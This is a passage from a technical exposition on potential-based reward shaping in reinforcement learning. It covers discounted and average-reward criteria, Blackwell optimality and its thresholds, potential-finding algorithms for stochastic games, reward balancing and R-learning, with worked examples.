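Terminal states are an exception. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must be zero there, so adding the same constant to every reward in an episodic task is no longer shaping and can change the optimal policy. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can either end the episode for a reward of 5 or wait for 0 per step. Adding 1 to every reward makes waiting forever worth 10 and ending immediately worth 6. Shaping with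 Φ = −10 before the end and 0 afterwards also adds 1 to each step of waiting, but it adds 10 to the final step. Ending immediately is then worth 15, still 5 more than waiting forever.

The discounted class also restricts changes to rewards collected only in passing, because a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, which is never zero. In the two-loop example with the extra start state S, the penalty of 1000 left every gain unchanged, but it lowers the discounted value of the penalized action by 1000 at every γ below 1.

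In that example, the reward changes that leave every gain the same have four parameters, and allowing a constant shift of all gains adds a fifth. At a fixed γ below 1, the changes that move all values equally have only four, one for the potential of each state.

For the wider class that preserves only the optimal set, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows any function ψ on the states and any new reward r′ for which

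r′(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action in s under the old reward. The function ψ then becomes the new optimal value function. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only changes that preserve the set of optimal policies at the given γ.

In the two-loop example, left is the only optimal action at H for every γ between 0 and 1. If we choose ψ = 0 everywhere, the new reward can be −1 for going right and 0 for everything else. This reward has the same optimal policy as the original at every such γ, so it also has the same Blackwell-optimal policy. But going right now has a gain of −0.5 and going left has a gain of 0, whereas their gains were originally equal. A reward change can therefore preserve the discounted-optimal policies at every γ and still remove a policy from the gain-optimal set.

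### Undiscounted shaping in a discounted problem

Suppose a designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards of an agent that discounts by γ. We can split this bonus into a safe part and a remainder:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ × Φ(s′)/γ − Φ(s)/γ] + (1/γ − 1) Φ(s).

The bracketed term is discounted shaping with the potential Φ/γ, which doesn't affect the comparison between policies. The remaining term is an extra reward of (1/γ − 1)Φ(s) for every step that starts in state s. This extra reward encourages the agent to reach states with high potential early and spend time in them.

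In the two-loop example with Φ(B) = 3 and γ = 0.9, the extra reward is (1/0.9 − 1) × 3 = 1/3 per visit to B. An agent that starts at H and always goes right visits B at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the extra reward is worth

(1/3) × 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58.

The value of right at H rises from 9.47 to 11.05 and overtakes left, which stays at 10.53. The shaped rewards for right are 3, −1, 3, −1, …, and adding them up directly gives the same discounted total, (3 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 11.05.

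With Φ(B) = k, left's lead at H is (2 − k)/(1 + γ). It changes sign at k = 2 for every γ, so adjusting the discount factor would not help.

An agent that follows the best policy for the shaped reward loses at most D in discounted value under the original reward, where D is the difference between the highest and lowest potential. This is because two policies that start in the same state collect the same extra reward at step 0, and at each later step their expected extra rewards differ by at most (1/γ − 1)D. Summing these differences with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on gives at most D.

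This limit doesn't depend on γ, whereas a difference in gain contributes an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). For γ close enough to one, the error can therefore only change the choice among gain-optimal policies.

### Discounted shaping in an average-reward problem

The opposite mistake is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards of an agent that maximises its average reward. The policy's new gain is

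g′ = g + P*(γPΦ − Φ) = g − (1 − γ) P*Φ,

because P*P = P*. Each gain therefore falls by (1 − γ) times the policy's average potential. The agent receives only γ times the potential of a state when it arrives but pays the full potential when it leaves, so it loses a fraction 1 − γ on every visit.

With Φ(B) = 3 and γ = 0.9, the agent receives 2.7 for going right and 2 − 3 = −1 for returning from B. The gain of right falls from 1 to 1.7/2 = 0.85. With Φ(B) = −3, the two rewards are −2.7 and 5, so the gain rises to 1.15 and right becomes the only gain-optimal stationary policy.

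The table shows the value of right at H for γ = 0.9, along with its gain. The value of left stays at 10.53 and its gain at 1 throughout, because an agent that starts at H and goes left never visits B.

| Bonus | Discounted value of right at H | Gain of right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.47 | 1 |
| Undiscounted, Φ(B) = 3 | 11.05 | 1 |
| Undiscounted, Φ(B) = −3 | 7.89 | 1 |
| Discounted, Φ(B) = 3 | 9.47 | 0.85 |
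| Discounted, Φ(B) = −3 | 9.47 | 1.15 |

A high potential at B makes B more attractive when the designer wrongly leaves out the discount factor and less attractive when the designer wrongly includes it. In the second case, a potential meant to guide the agent towards a region can drive it away.

Negative potentials cause problems in ordinary navigation tasks. Suppose a robot fetches goods from a shelf 20 steps from the loading bay and earns 20 for each round trip of 40 steps, so its gain is 0.5. The designer uses minus the distance to the bay as the potential, with γ = 0.9. A robot that stands still at the shelf then receives a bonus of −18 + 20 = 2 at every step. A robot that keeps working is on average 10 steps from the bay, so shaping raises its gain by only 0.1 × 10 = 1, to 1.5. Standing still is therefore better than working under the average-reward criterion.

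A discounted agent would not be misled in the same way, because the discounted bonuses for standing still add up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and every other policy that starts at the shelf receives the same total bonus. Müller and Kudenko observe that a negative potential gives positive bonuses even for small moves in the wrong direction. In a discounted problem, this can slow learning but does not change the optimal policy.

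An average-reward agent that follows the best policy for the wrongly shaped reward loses at most (1 − γ)D of its original gain. Raising γ makes this loss small if the potential stays fixed, but designers may use estimates of discounted value as potentials, and these can grow with γ. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms that it can never leave, one with a reward of 3 per step and the other with a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, their discounted values are 30 and 10. With these values as the potential, the shaped reward for staying is 3 + 27 − 30 = 0 in the better room and 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 in the other. At γ = 0.99, the values are 300 and 100, and both shaped rewards are again 0. The same is true for every γ below 1, so the shaped reward gives an average-reward agent no reason to prefer the better room.

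A designer who knows Φ can fix this by adding (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to each shaped reward, which turns discounted shaping into undiscounted shaping. In the two-loop example with Φ(B) = 3, this adds 0.3 to the reward for each arrival at B.

### A potential built for another discount factor

Both mistakes are cases of a more general mismatch, in which the designer builds the bonus with one discount factor, δ, and the agent uses another, γ. The same split gives

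δΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ × (δ/γ)Φ(s′) − (δ/γ)Φ(s)] + (δ/γ − 1) Φ(s).

The bracketed term is shaping for discount factor γ with the potential (δ/γ)Φ. Setting δ = 1 gives the formula for undiscounted shaping in a discounted problem. Setting γ = 1 leaves an extra reward of −(1 − δ)Φ(s), which lowered the gains.

The ranking theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* implies that such a bonus preserves the ranking of policies at γ only if the formula's leftover state reward reduces to scaling, shaping for γ and redistribution, which it generally doesn't.

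No guarantee can cover every reward function and every potential unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. Suppose two actions in some state have different transition probabilities. Let u be a function whose expected value at the next state differs between them, and let P be the transition matrix of some policy. Choose Φ so that the leftover state reward equals u − γPu, which changes that policy's value by u. If this reward changed every policy's value equally, the expected value of u at the next state would be the same for both actions, which contradicts the choice of u. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal before shaping. The mismatched bonus gives them different values, so some are no longer optimal.

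This statement about equivalence classes means that shaping for δ does not in general stay inside the class for γ. It doesn't measure how far a particular bonus moves the values or show that the bonus changes the best policy in a particular problem. For instance, if Φ(A) = Φ(B) in the two-loop example, a bonus built for any δ leaves the best policy unchanged at any γ, because both loops collect the same potential at the same steps.

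### One reward function for every γ near one

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to one. One way to combine shaping with this criterion is to recompute the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each γ. Under every policy, the value of each state s then shifts by −Φ(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same and the Blackwell-optimal policies never change. However, this method uses a different reward function for each γ.

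Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe how the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy. Recomputing the bonus leaves these intervals unchanged. The paper also explains that this division fails for criteria that penalise or favour risk, because the best discounted policy may change over time, and comparing finitely many stationary policies is then not enough.

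A designer who raises γ during training should therefore recompute the bonuses, including those in stored experience that the agent reuses. Bahrpeyma warns of a related problem when potentials change during training. The bonuses no longer telescope if the program updates the next state's potential in a stored transition but not the current state's.

The definition of Blackwell optimality, however, holds the reward function fixed as γ varies. A bonus built for δ = 0.99 is then unsafe, because it can change even the gain-optimal policies. In the two-loop example with Φ(B) = −3, the bonus makes the rewards on the right-hand loop −2.97 and 5. With these rewards fixed, left is better at γ = 0.99, where the bonus is correct, but right is better for every γ above 0.994 and is therefore Blackwell-optimal.

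Undiscounted shaping at least preserves the gains. But its extra state reward doesn't disappear as γ approaches 1. The reward per step, (1/γ − 1)Φ(s), shrinks to zero while the number of steps that matter grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Their combined effect is

(1/γ − 1)(I − γP)⁻¹ Φ → P*Φ,

by the same averaging argument that gave the expansion of V_γ. Together with the −Φ/γ from the bracket, this makes the total change in value tend to −Φ + P*Φ, which is the change in bias found earlier. With Φ(B) = 3, right is better than left at every γ between 0 and 1, so shaping has replaced the Blackwell-optimal policy.

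Undiscounted shaping can also pass the bias test and still change which policies are Blackwell-optimal. In the earlier example, an agent two steps from the end of an episode can take a reward of 1 now or at the next step. Both choices have bias 1, but only taking the reward now is Blackwell-optimal. Suppose the state the agent reaches by waiting has potential 2 and all other states, including the terminal one, have potential 0. Undiscounted shaping changes the rewards for waiting from 0 and 1 to 2 and −1. The bias is still 1, and the average potential is 0 for both choices, so the bias-optimal set is unchanged. But waiting is now worth 2 − γ, which exceeds 1 for every γ below 1, so only waiting is Blackwell-optimal. Discounted shaping recomputed for each γ would have left the value of waiting at γ.

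### Changes that are safe at every γ

Some fixed changes do move all policies' values equally at every γ near one. Let d be a change in the rewards. From a given start state, it changes a policy's value by

E[d₀] + γ E[d₁] + γ² E[d₂] + …,

where E[d_t] is the expected change in reward at step t under that policy. If two policies have the same sum for every γ in some interval below 1, all the coefficients of these two power series must be equal. The expected change at each future step must therefore be the same under every policy. Conversely, if it is, all values move equally at every γ.

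The condition for Blackwell optimality is stricter than those for the other criteria, because the reward changes must agree between policies at every step. For the gain, only their long-run average has to agree, and for a single γ, only their discounted sum.

One can check the condition without listing policies:

1. The change must be the same for every action in a state. Call it w₀(s).
2. Compute the expected value of w₀ at the next state for each action. It must again be the same for every action in a state. Call it w₁(s).
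3. Repeat with w₁, w₂ and so on. In a problem with n states, it is enough to check w₀ to w_{n−1}, because every later vector is a weighted sum of these.

The last step follows from the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which implies that the nth power of an n-by-n matrix is a weighted sum of its lower powers.

A constant shift always passes. In the two-loop example, a change passes exactly when it adds the same number x to the rewards for both actions at H and the same number y to the rewards at A and B. Every policy starting at H then receives the extra rewards x, y, x, y, …, whichever loop it takes. Undiscounted shaping with Φ(A) = Φ(B) = k and Φ(H) = 0 is the case x = k and y = −k.

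As with the other criteria, a change can fail this test and still keep the optimal set. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, left's lead at H shrinks from 2/(1 + γ) to 1/(1 + γ) but stays positive, so left is still Blackwell-optimal.

In a unichain problem, there is a useful condition under which undiscounted shaping is safe for any potential: the average-reward optimality equation has only one maximising action in each state. To see why, take a Blackwell-optimal policy with gain g and bias h. For γ near one, no single action can improve on it, so

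r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_γ(s′) ≤ V_γ(s).

Substituting V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + … and letting γ approach 1 gives r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ≤ g + h(s), with equality for the policy's own actions. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore takes an action that maximises the left-hand side in every state. Undiscounted shaping doesn't change which actions are maximising, so if each state has only one, the same policy is Blackwell-optimal before and after shaping. Both examples in which shaping changed the Blackwell-optimal policy had a state with two maximising actions.

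Even when shaping preserves the Blackwell-optimal policy, it can change how close to one γ must be for that policy to be optimal. Suppose an agent can choose between two routes to the end of an episode. The first gives rewards of 5 and then 0, and the second gives 4 and then 0, so the first is better at every γ. If the state halfway along the second route has potential 1000, undiscounted shaping makes that route worth 4 + 1000(1 − γ). The first route is then better only when γ is above 0.999. The one-off bonus discussed earlier had a similar effect.

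### How close to one γ must be

Allamigeon and colleagues define the Blackwell threshold as the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal. If the threshold is known, an ordinary discounted algorithm with a discount factor above it finds a Blackwell-optimal policy.

Their bounds apply to problems with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. They are stated in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to 1 − γ when γ is near one. Any γ is large enough if its interest rate is below

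1 / [4 W M^{n−1} C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a, and ⌊x⌋ rounds x down. They also construct problems in which the interest rate at the threshold is at most 1/[(2W − 1)M^{n−1}], so the factor M^{n−1} is unavoidable in the worst case.

When n, W and M are all 10, the first formula guarantees that an interest rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ is small enough. The second implies that some ten-state problem needs a rate below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Algorithms for discounted problems typically take longer as 1/(1 − γ) grows, so discount factors this close to one are of little practical use.

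In the construction's home state, an agent can stay for a reward of 0 or gamble for a positive reward. Each gamble has a 1/M chance of moving the agent onto a chain of states. Each further step along the chain also has a 1/M chance of succeeding, and otherwise the agent returns home. The chain ends in a state that gives a reward of −1 forever. An agent that keeps gambling will almost certainly end up there, so staying home has the higher gain. But reaching that state requires so many steps on average that only an agent with an extremely high γ takes it into account.

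Deterministic problems are easier, particularly for gain optimality alone, where an interest rate below 1/[4W C(n + 1, 3)] suffices when n is at least 5. For n = W = 10 this is 1/6600, so γ = 0.9999 is enough. For Blackwell optimality, the logarithm of the required 1/ρ grows at most about as fast as √n × log n when W is fixed. In the hardest known examples it grows like the cube root of n log n, so the exact growth rate is still unknown. Allamigeon and colleagues also give the first bounds for the gain and bias criteria in multichain problems with random transitions, and these bounds also contain the factor M^{n−1}.

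All these bounds are worst cases. The two-loop example has n = 3, W = 2 and M = 1. For these values, the general formula gives an interest rate of 1/48, or γ = 48/49, although left is optimal at every γ between 0 and 1.

The restriction to whole numbers matters for anyone who edits rewards. Fractions can be scaled up to whole numbers without changing the threshold, but this raises W. If the payment at B rises from 2 to 2.01, right becomes the Blackwell-optimal policy, but it beats left at H only when γ is above 2/2.01 ≈ 0.995. With a payment of 2 + ε, the threshold is 2/(2 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0, left is optimal at every γ, so the threshold drops to 0. A tiny reward edit can therefore require a much higher discount factor, and no bound below 1 holds for all real-valued rewards.

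### Finding Blackwell-optimal policies from data

Boone and Tuynman point out that this jump also makes the threshold hard to use when an agent must estimate rewards and transitions from noisy data. Their algorithm avoids discount factors. It tries actions at random, builds an estimated model, and runs policy iteration on the gain, the bias and the higher-order criteria in turn. At each stage it treats actions as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance, which shrinks as t^(−1/4) after t steps. Without the tolerance, small estimation errors would break genuine ties at random, and the algorithm would never reach the criterion that should decide between the tied actions.

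In any communicating problem, the probability that the algorithm recommends a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal tends to zero. Deciding when the algorithm can stop is harder. Boone and Tuynman call a policy Bellman-optimal if its own gain and bias satisfy the average-reward optimality equations. They prove that an algorithm can stop in finite time with a guaranteed bound on its error probability if and only if there is exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. The condition is the same whether the aim is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality.

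The original two-loop example fails this condition, because the biases of left and right both solve the equation. Undiscounted shaping can't change this in a unichain problem, since it doesn't change the maximising actions. For the same reason, we can still stop after shaping when there is only one Bellman-optimal policy, and we saw above that shaping then also preserves the Blackwell-optimal policy.

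### Using the discount factor to shorten reasoning

Because Blackwell optimality breaks ties in favour of earlier rewards, a designer can use it to make an agent finish sooner. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question. Each step produces one token, a short piece of text, and a correct final answer gives a reward of 1. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct responses take L steps on average, its discounted value for γ near one is approximately

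p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy in the class of policies considered and, among the equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses on average.

How close γ must be to one again depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and always takes 200 steps, while another is right 89% of the time and always takes 100. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.9999.

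In their experiments, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, but did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, responses became 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter for another, with almost no change in accuracy. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker required.

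They tried different values of γ and kept the one that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The unchanged accuracy on GSM8K is therefore partly due to this selection. On a set of olympiad problems, one model's responses became a third shorter, but its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. In a separate test, lowering γ further kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy, as expected below the Blackwell threshold.

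## Using a potential to make the best action visible

When the best achievable gain is the same from every start state, the optimal bias is a potential that makes long-run planning unnecessary. After shaping with it, an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate expected reward is gain-optimal.

### The optimal bias as a potential

Let g and h solve the average-reward optimality equation, and shape with Φ = h. Subtracting h(s) from both sides of the equation gives

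max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) } = g for every state s.

The expression in braces is the shaped expected reward. It is at most g for every action, and in every state it equals g for at least one. An agent that always takes such an action has a shaped expected reward of g at every step, so it passes the earlier test for gain optimality under the original reward.

Suppose the reward at B in the two-loop example rises from 2 to 3. The gain from going right is then 1.5, while the gain from going left is still 1. An agent that considers only the next reward still goes left, because the next reward is 2 on the left and 0 on the right. The optimal bias is −0.75 at H, −2.25 at A and 0.75 at B.

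| State and action | Original reward | Reward shaped with the optimal bias |
|---|---|---|
| H, left | 2 | 0.5 |
| A | 0 | 1.5 |
| H, right | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 |

The same short-sighted agent now goes right. The shaped reward for going left is 1 less than the gain, which is what the agent loses by going round the left-hand loop once and earning a total of 2 instead of 3.

### The tie-break that disappears

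With the original payment of 2 at B, the optimal bias is 0.5 at H, −0.5 at A and 1.5 at B. The shaped rewards are

- going left: 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1
- at A: 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- going right: 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1
- at B: 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1

Every policy now earns 1 at every step, so all of them are gain-optimal. But every policy also has a bias of 0 from every state, whereas left's bias used to be 1 higher than right's. The long-run average potential is 0 for left and 1 for right, so shaping raised right's bias by 1 relative to left's and closed the gap. The policies also tie at every discount factor, so left is no longer the only Blackwell-optimal choice.

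The same thing happens in any problem with a constant best gain. A policy that uses only maximising actions earns g at every step of the shaped problem, so its bias is 0. The shaped reward can still distinguish gain-optimal policies that lose reward before reaching their recurrent states. In Lewis and Puterman's example, where the first reward is either 100 or 1, the shaped rewards are 100 − 99 = 1 and 1 − 99 = −98, so the better action is easy to identify.

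A designer who keeps Φ can recover the lost tie-break with the two-stage procedure described earlier, but the shaped rewards alone are not enough. If left gave its reward on the second step and right on the first, right would be bias-optimal, yet shaping with that problem's optimal bias would also make all four rewards 1.

### Canonical forms in games

The same idea works when an opponent tries to lower the average. In a mean-payoff game, a maximiser and a minimiser move in turn between positions, each move carries a reward, and at random positions chance picks the move. *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015) defines a local value for each position. This is the highest reward among the available moves if the maximiser chooses there, the lowest if the minimiser chooses, and the expected reward if chance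 does.

Suppose some potential makes every local value equal to m. A maximiser who always takes the locally best move gets m on each of its own moves, at least m on each of the opponent's, and m on average at random positions. A minimiser can keep the average at or below m in the same way. So m is the value of the game from every position, and both players can play optimally without looking ahead.

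When the value depends on the starting position, Boros and colleagues say a game is in canonical form if each local value equals the value of the game from that position and every locally optimal move leads to a position with the same value. They credit Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan (1988) with showing that a potential that puts the game in this form always exists if there are no random positions. In earlier work, they extended the result to games with random positions.

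The robot on the steep slope shows why the second condition is necessary. It can earn 3 per step at the top or 1 per step at the bottom, and suppose going down earns 10 once. Staying at the top and staying at the bottom both have a bias of 0, so shaping with the optimal bias would leave the reward for descending at 10, and a short-sighted robot would go down. A potential of −8 at the bottom and 0 at the top cuts that reward to 2, which is less than the 3 for staying. With −7 the two would tie, and a robot that broke the tie by descending would earn 1 per step forever.

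Boros and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, so their potential x is −Φ. In a decision process with a constant best gain, x is minus the optimal bias.

### An algorithm that levels the local values

To find the potential, Boros and colleagues start from zero and repeatedly lower x at the positions with high local values, which they call "pumping". In terms of Φ, the algorithm is as follows.

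1. Compute every local value, and divide the range from the lowest to the highest into four equal bands.
2. Raise Φ by the same amount δ at every position in the upper two bands. Moves from the upper half to the lower half now earn δ less, moves in the other direction earn δ more, and moves within a half don't change. Local values in the upper half can therefore only fall, and those in the lower half can only rise.
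3. Make δ as large as possible without pushing any position from the upper half into the bottom band or any position from the lower half into the top band. A position that has reached the middle two bands then never leaves them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the same bands, until the top or bottom band is empty. The range has then shrunk by at least a quarter. Replace the potentials with smaller ones that keep the local values within the new range, since otherwise they could grow exponentially, and return to step 1.
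5. Stop when the range is small enough, or when the potentials show that the value differs between positions.

Take the two-loop example with a payment of 3 at B. The local values start at 2, 0 and 3, so H and B are in the upper half, and the largest allowed δ is 1.25. In the next round only B is in the upper half, and δ is about 1.69. (The potentials are still small here, so the example skips the replacement in step 4.)

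| | Local value at H | At A | At B | Range | Locally best move at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Left |
| After one round | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.25 | Left |
| After two rounds | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 0.44 | Right |

At any point, the best gain lies between the lowest and highest local values. *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* proves the sharper result that some potential makes every local value at least t if and only if the value of the game is at least t from every position. After two rounds, an agent that takes the locally best move averages at least 1.25, and no policy averages more than 1.69. Both loops take two steps and have whole-number rewards, so their averages are multiples of ½. The only multiple of ½ between these bounds is 1.5, so going right is optimal, and we can stop before the local values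 are exactly equal.

Boros and colleagues apply the same reasoning more generally. When rewards are whole numbers and probabilities are rational, two different values cannot be arbitrarily close, so if the range is small enough, the locally best moves must be optimal.

The algorithm reaches a common local value only if the game has the same value everywhere. If the value differs between positions, the algorithm finds two groups of positions that prove it. The maximiser can keep play inside the first group, and the minimiser can keep it inside the second, whatever the opponent does. In a decision process, the second group would be a set of states that the agent can never leave. A communicating decision process has no such set except the whole state space, so the algorithm always reaches a common local value.

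### How long the algorithm takes

For a game with n positions, k of them random, whole-number rewards of size at most R and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/D, the running time is at most

(a polynomial in n) × (2D)^O(k) × R log R,

where O(k) stands for at most a constant times k. This is practical only if there are few random positions and the rewards are not too large. When values differ between positions, the algorithm directly finds only the positions with the highest and lowest values. Boros and colleagues handle the others by trying out possible values for the random positions, which raises the bound to (nDk)^O(k) × R times a power of log R.

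These bounds reflect real difficulties. In one of their examples, with one player and no chance, two positions change places about 2R times before they settle. Another example is a chain of 2l + 1 random positions with no choices. The agent earns 1 per step at one end and −1 per step at the other. It drifts towards one of the ends and stays near it for a very long time before crossing to the other. The gain is 0 by symmetry, but the bias is very large because it includes everything earned before the first crossing. Their equations imply that the potentials of neighbouring positions must differ by as much as (D − 1)^l. With 21 positions and D = 10, that is about 3.5 billion, although no reward exceeds 1 in size. An algorithm that starts with potentials of zero and adjusts them in small steps therefore needs a very long time to reach such values.

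Boros and colleagues also adapted pumping to games in which both players choose at the same time. For any tolerance ε, their algorithm finds either a potential proving that all values lie within 24ε of each other or strategies proving that two values differ by more than ε. Its running time is at most doubly exponential in the number of positions.

### Reward balancing, the discounted counterpart

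With a discount factor γ below 1, the optimal value function V* takes the place of the optimal bias. Discounted shaping with Φ = V* turns the reward into

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s).

This is the advantage of action a, the value of taking a once and then acting optimally minus the value of acting optimally from the start. It is never positive, and it is zero for optimal actions.

*MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2024) builds a class of algorithms, called reward balancing, on this fact. Reward balancing always uses the policy that takes the highest immediate reward, and adjusts the reward by discounted shaping until that policy is optimal. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead keep the reward fixed and improve the policy. The adjustments change the value of each state but not the advantage of any action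 under any policy.

Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, define a problem as being in normal form if its optimal value is zero in every state. They prove that this holds exactly when the highest reward in every state is zero, and that discounted shaping can bring any reward function to exactly one normal form. Average-reward problems can have many canonical forms, because solutions of the optimality equation can differ by more than a constant, as in the two-room example.

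The simplest way to balance rewards is to use each state's highest current reward as its potential, shape, and repeat. After some number of rounds with total potential V, the highest reward in state s is

max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) } − V(s).

Adding this to V(s) gives the maximum itself. This is value iteration, the standard method for computing V* by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the discounted optimality equation. Baroncini and colleagues treat choosing the adjustment as a control problem, with the reward function as the state of the system and the potential as the input. In their simulations with uncertain transition probabilities, their method found better policies than the previous reward-balancing method.

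Unlike the average-reward version, the discounted normal form keeps the tie-break in the two-loop example. With the original reward of 2 at B, the shaped rewards are −2(1 − γ) for going right and 0 for everything else. Going right therefore has a shaped reward of −0.2 at γ = 0.9 and −0.02 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the total discounted loss from always going right stays near 1, but it is spread over more trips, so the loss per trip approaches 0. In general, the normal form approaches the average-reward shaped reward minus g as γ approaches 1, provided the best gain is constant.

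Small differences of this kind are easy to miss when the model is only an estimate. Baroncini and colleagues warn that normalising with an inaccurate model can make two policies look equally good when only one is optimal in the real problem, and a tie-breaking rule may then select the wrong one.

### What it costs to find the potential

Finding the ideal potential amounts to solving the problem. With that potential, one can find the best gain and an optimal policy by comparing the shaped rewards in each state. Conversely, if a policy's gain and bias satisfy the optimality equation, solving the linear equations for its bias gives the potential.

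In a communicating decision process, two linear programs are enough to find a suitable potential. The first, used earlier to test reward changes, finds the best gain g and a potential h that keeps every shaped reward at or below g. This h may leave the best shaped reward below g in some states, where a short-sighted agent could choose a wrong action. The second program keeps g fixed, sets h to 0 in one state that recurs under a gain-optimal policy, and minimises the sum of h over all states under the same constraints. If the best shaped reward were below g in some other state, we could lower h there without violating any constraint, so at the minimum the best shaped reward equals g in every state.

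Linear programs could already be solved in polynomial time, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the known bounds on the number of arithmetic operations grew with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm whose bound does not depend on the number of digits.

Finding a polynomial-time algorithm was harder for games. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) still listed this as a major open problem, even without random positions. They proved that variants of policy iteration take polynomial time on average if small random noise is added to the rewards. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) has since reported a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies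 in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, the class that Boros and colleagues study.

Checking a proposed potential takes much less computation than finding one, since it requires only one pass over the state-action pairs. If the highest shaped rewards in each state lie within ε of each other, the policy that picks the actions with those rewards has a gain within ε of the best, by the argument used for pumping. An approximate potential can therefore be useful, including to an agent that is learning.

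## Choosing a potential for an average-reward learner

The optimal bias is unknown when learning starts, but the learner's designer often has a rough idea of which states or actions are good. A potential lets the learner use that idea. Four choices matter in practice.

1. Use undiscounted shaping, because the discounted form changes the gains.
2. Decide whether the potential depends on the state alone or also on the action. A potential that depends on the action needs a correction when the agent chooses what to do.
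3. Keep the shaped rewards within the range that the algorithm assumes.
4. Judge the learned policy by the original reward.

### What a potential does to R-learning

R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, is a classic algorithm for average reward. It keeps an estimate ρ of the best gain and a value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. This value estimates the total of reward minus gain that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it computes

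error = r − ρ + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The learner then adds a small multiple of the error to Q(s, a) and another to ρ. It usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it tries another.

Now suppose a second agent learns values Q̂ from a reward shaped with a state potential. Its error is

r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − ρ + max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a).

If we write Q for Q̂ + Φ, this is the first agent's error, so a shaped learner that starts with Q̂ = 0 behaves like an unshaped learner that starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). Bahrpeyma describes the same equivalence for discounted Q-learning, which Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003. The equivalence holds for tables of values, and only if adding a constant to all the values in a state doesn't affect the agent's choice there. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks.

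For a table-based learner, a potential is a first guess at the values. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it until the updates have corrected the guess. Adding a constant to Φ makes no difference in the average-reward setting. It does change the rewards in discounted shaping, and Müller and Kudenko found that such a shift can noticeably change how well deep reinforcement learning works.

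### Potentials that depend on the action

Some advice is about what to do, not where to be. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, allow a potential Φ(s, a) for this purpose. They present their method as the first shaping framework for average-reward learning, although Dai and Walter had already used state potentials in that setting in 2019. Their bonus is

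Φ(s′, a*(s′)) − Φ(s, a),

where a*(s′) is the optimal action in the next state under the original reward.

An agent that follows the optimal policy takes a*(s′) next, so its bonuses telescope and its gain stays the same. Under any other policy, the bonuses may not telescope. The agent receives Φ(s, a*(s)) when it arrives in s and loses Φ(s, a) when it takes action a, so its gain changes by the long-run average of Φ(s, a*(s)) − Φ(s, a).

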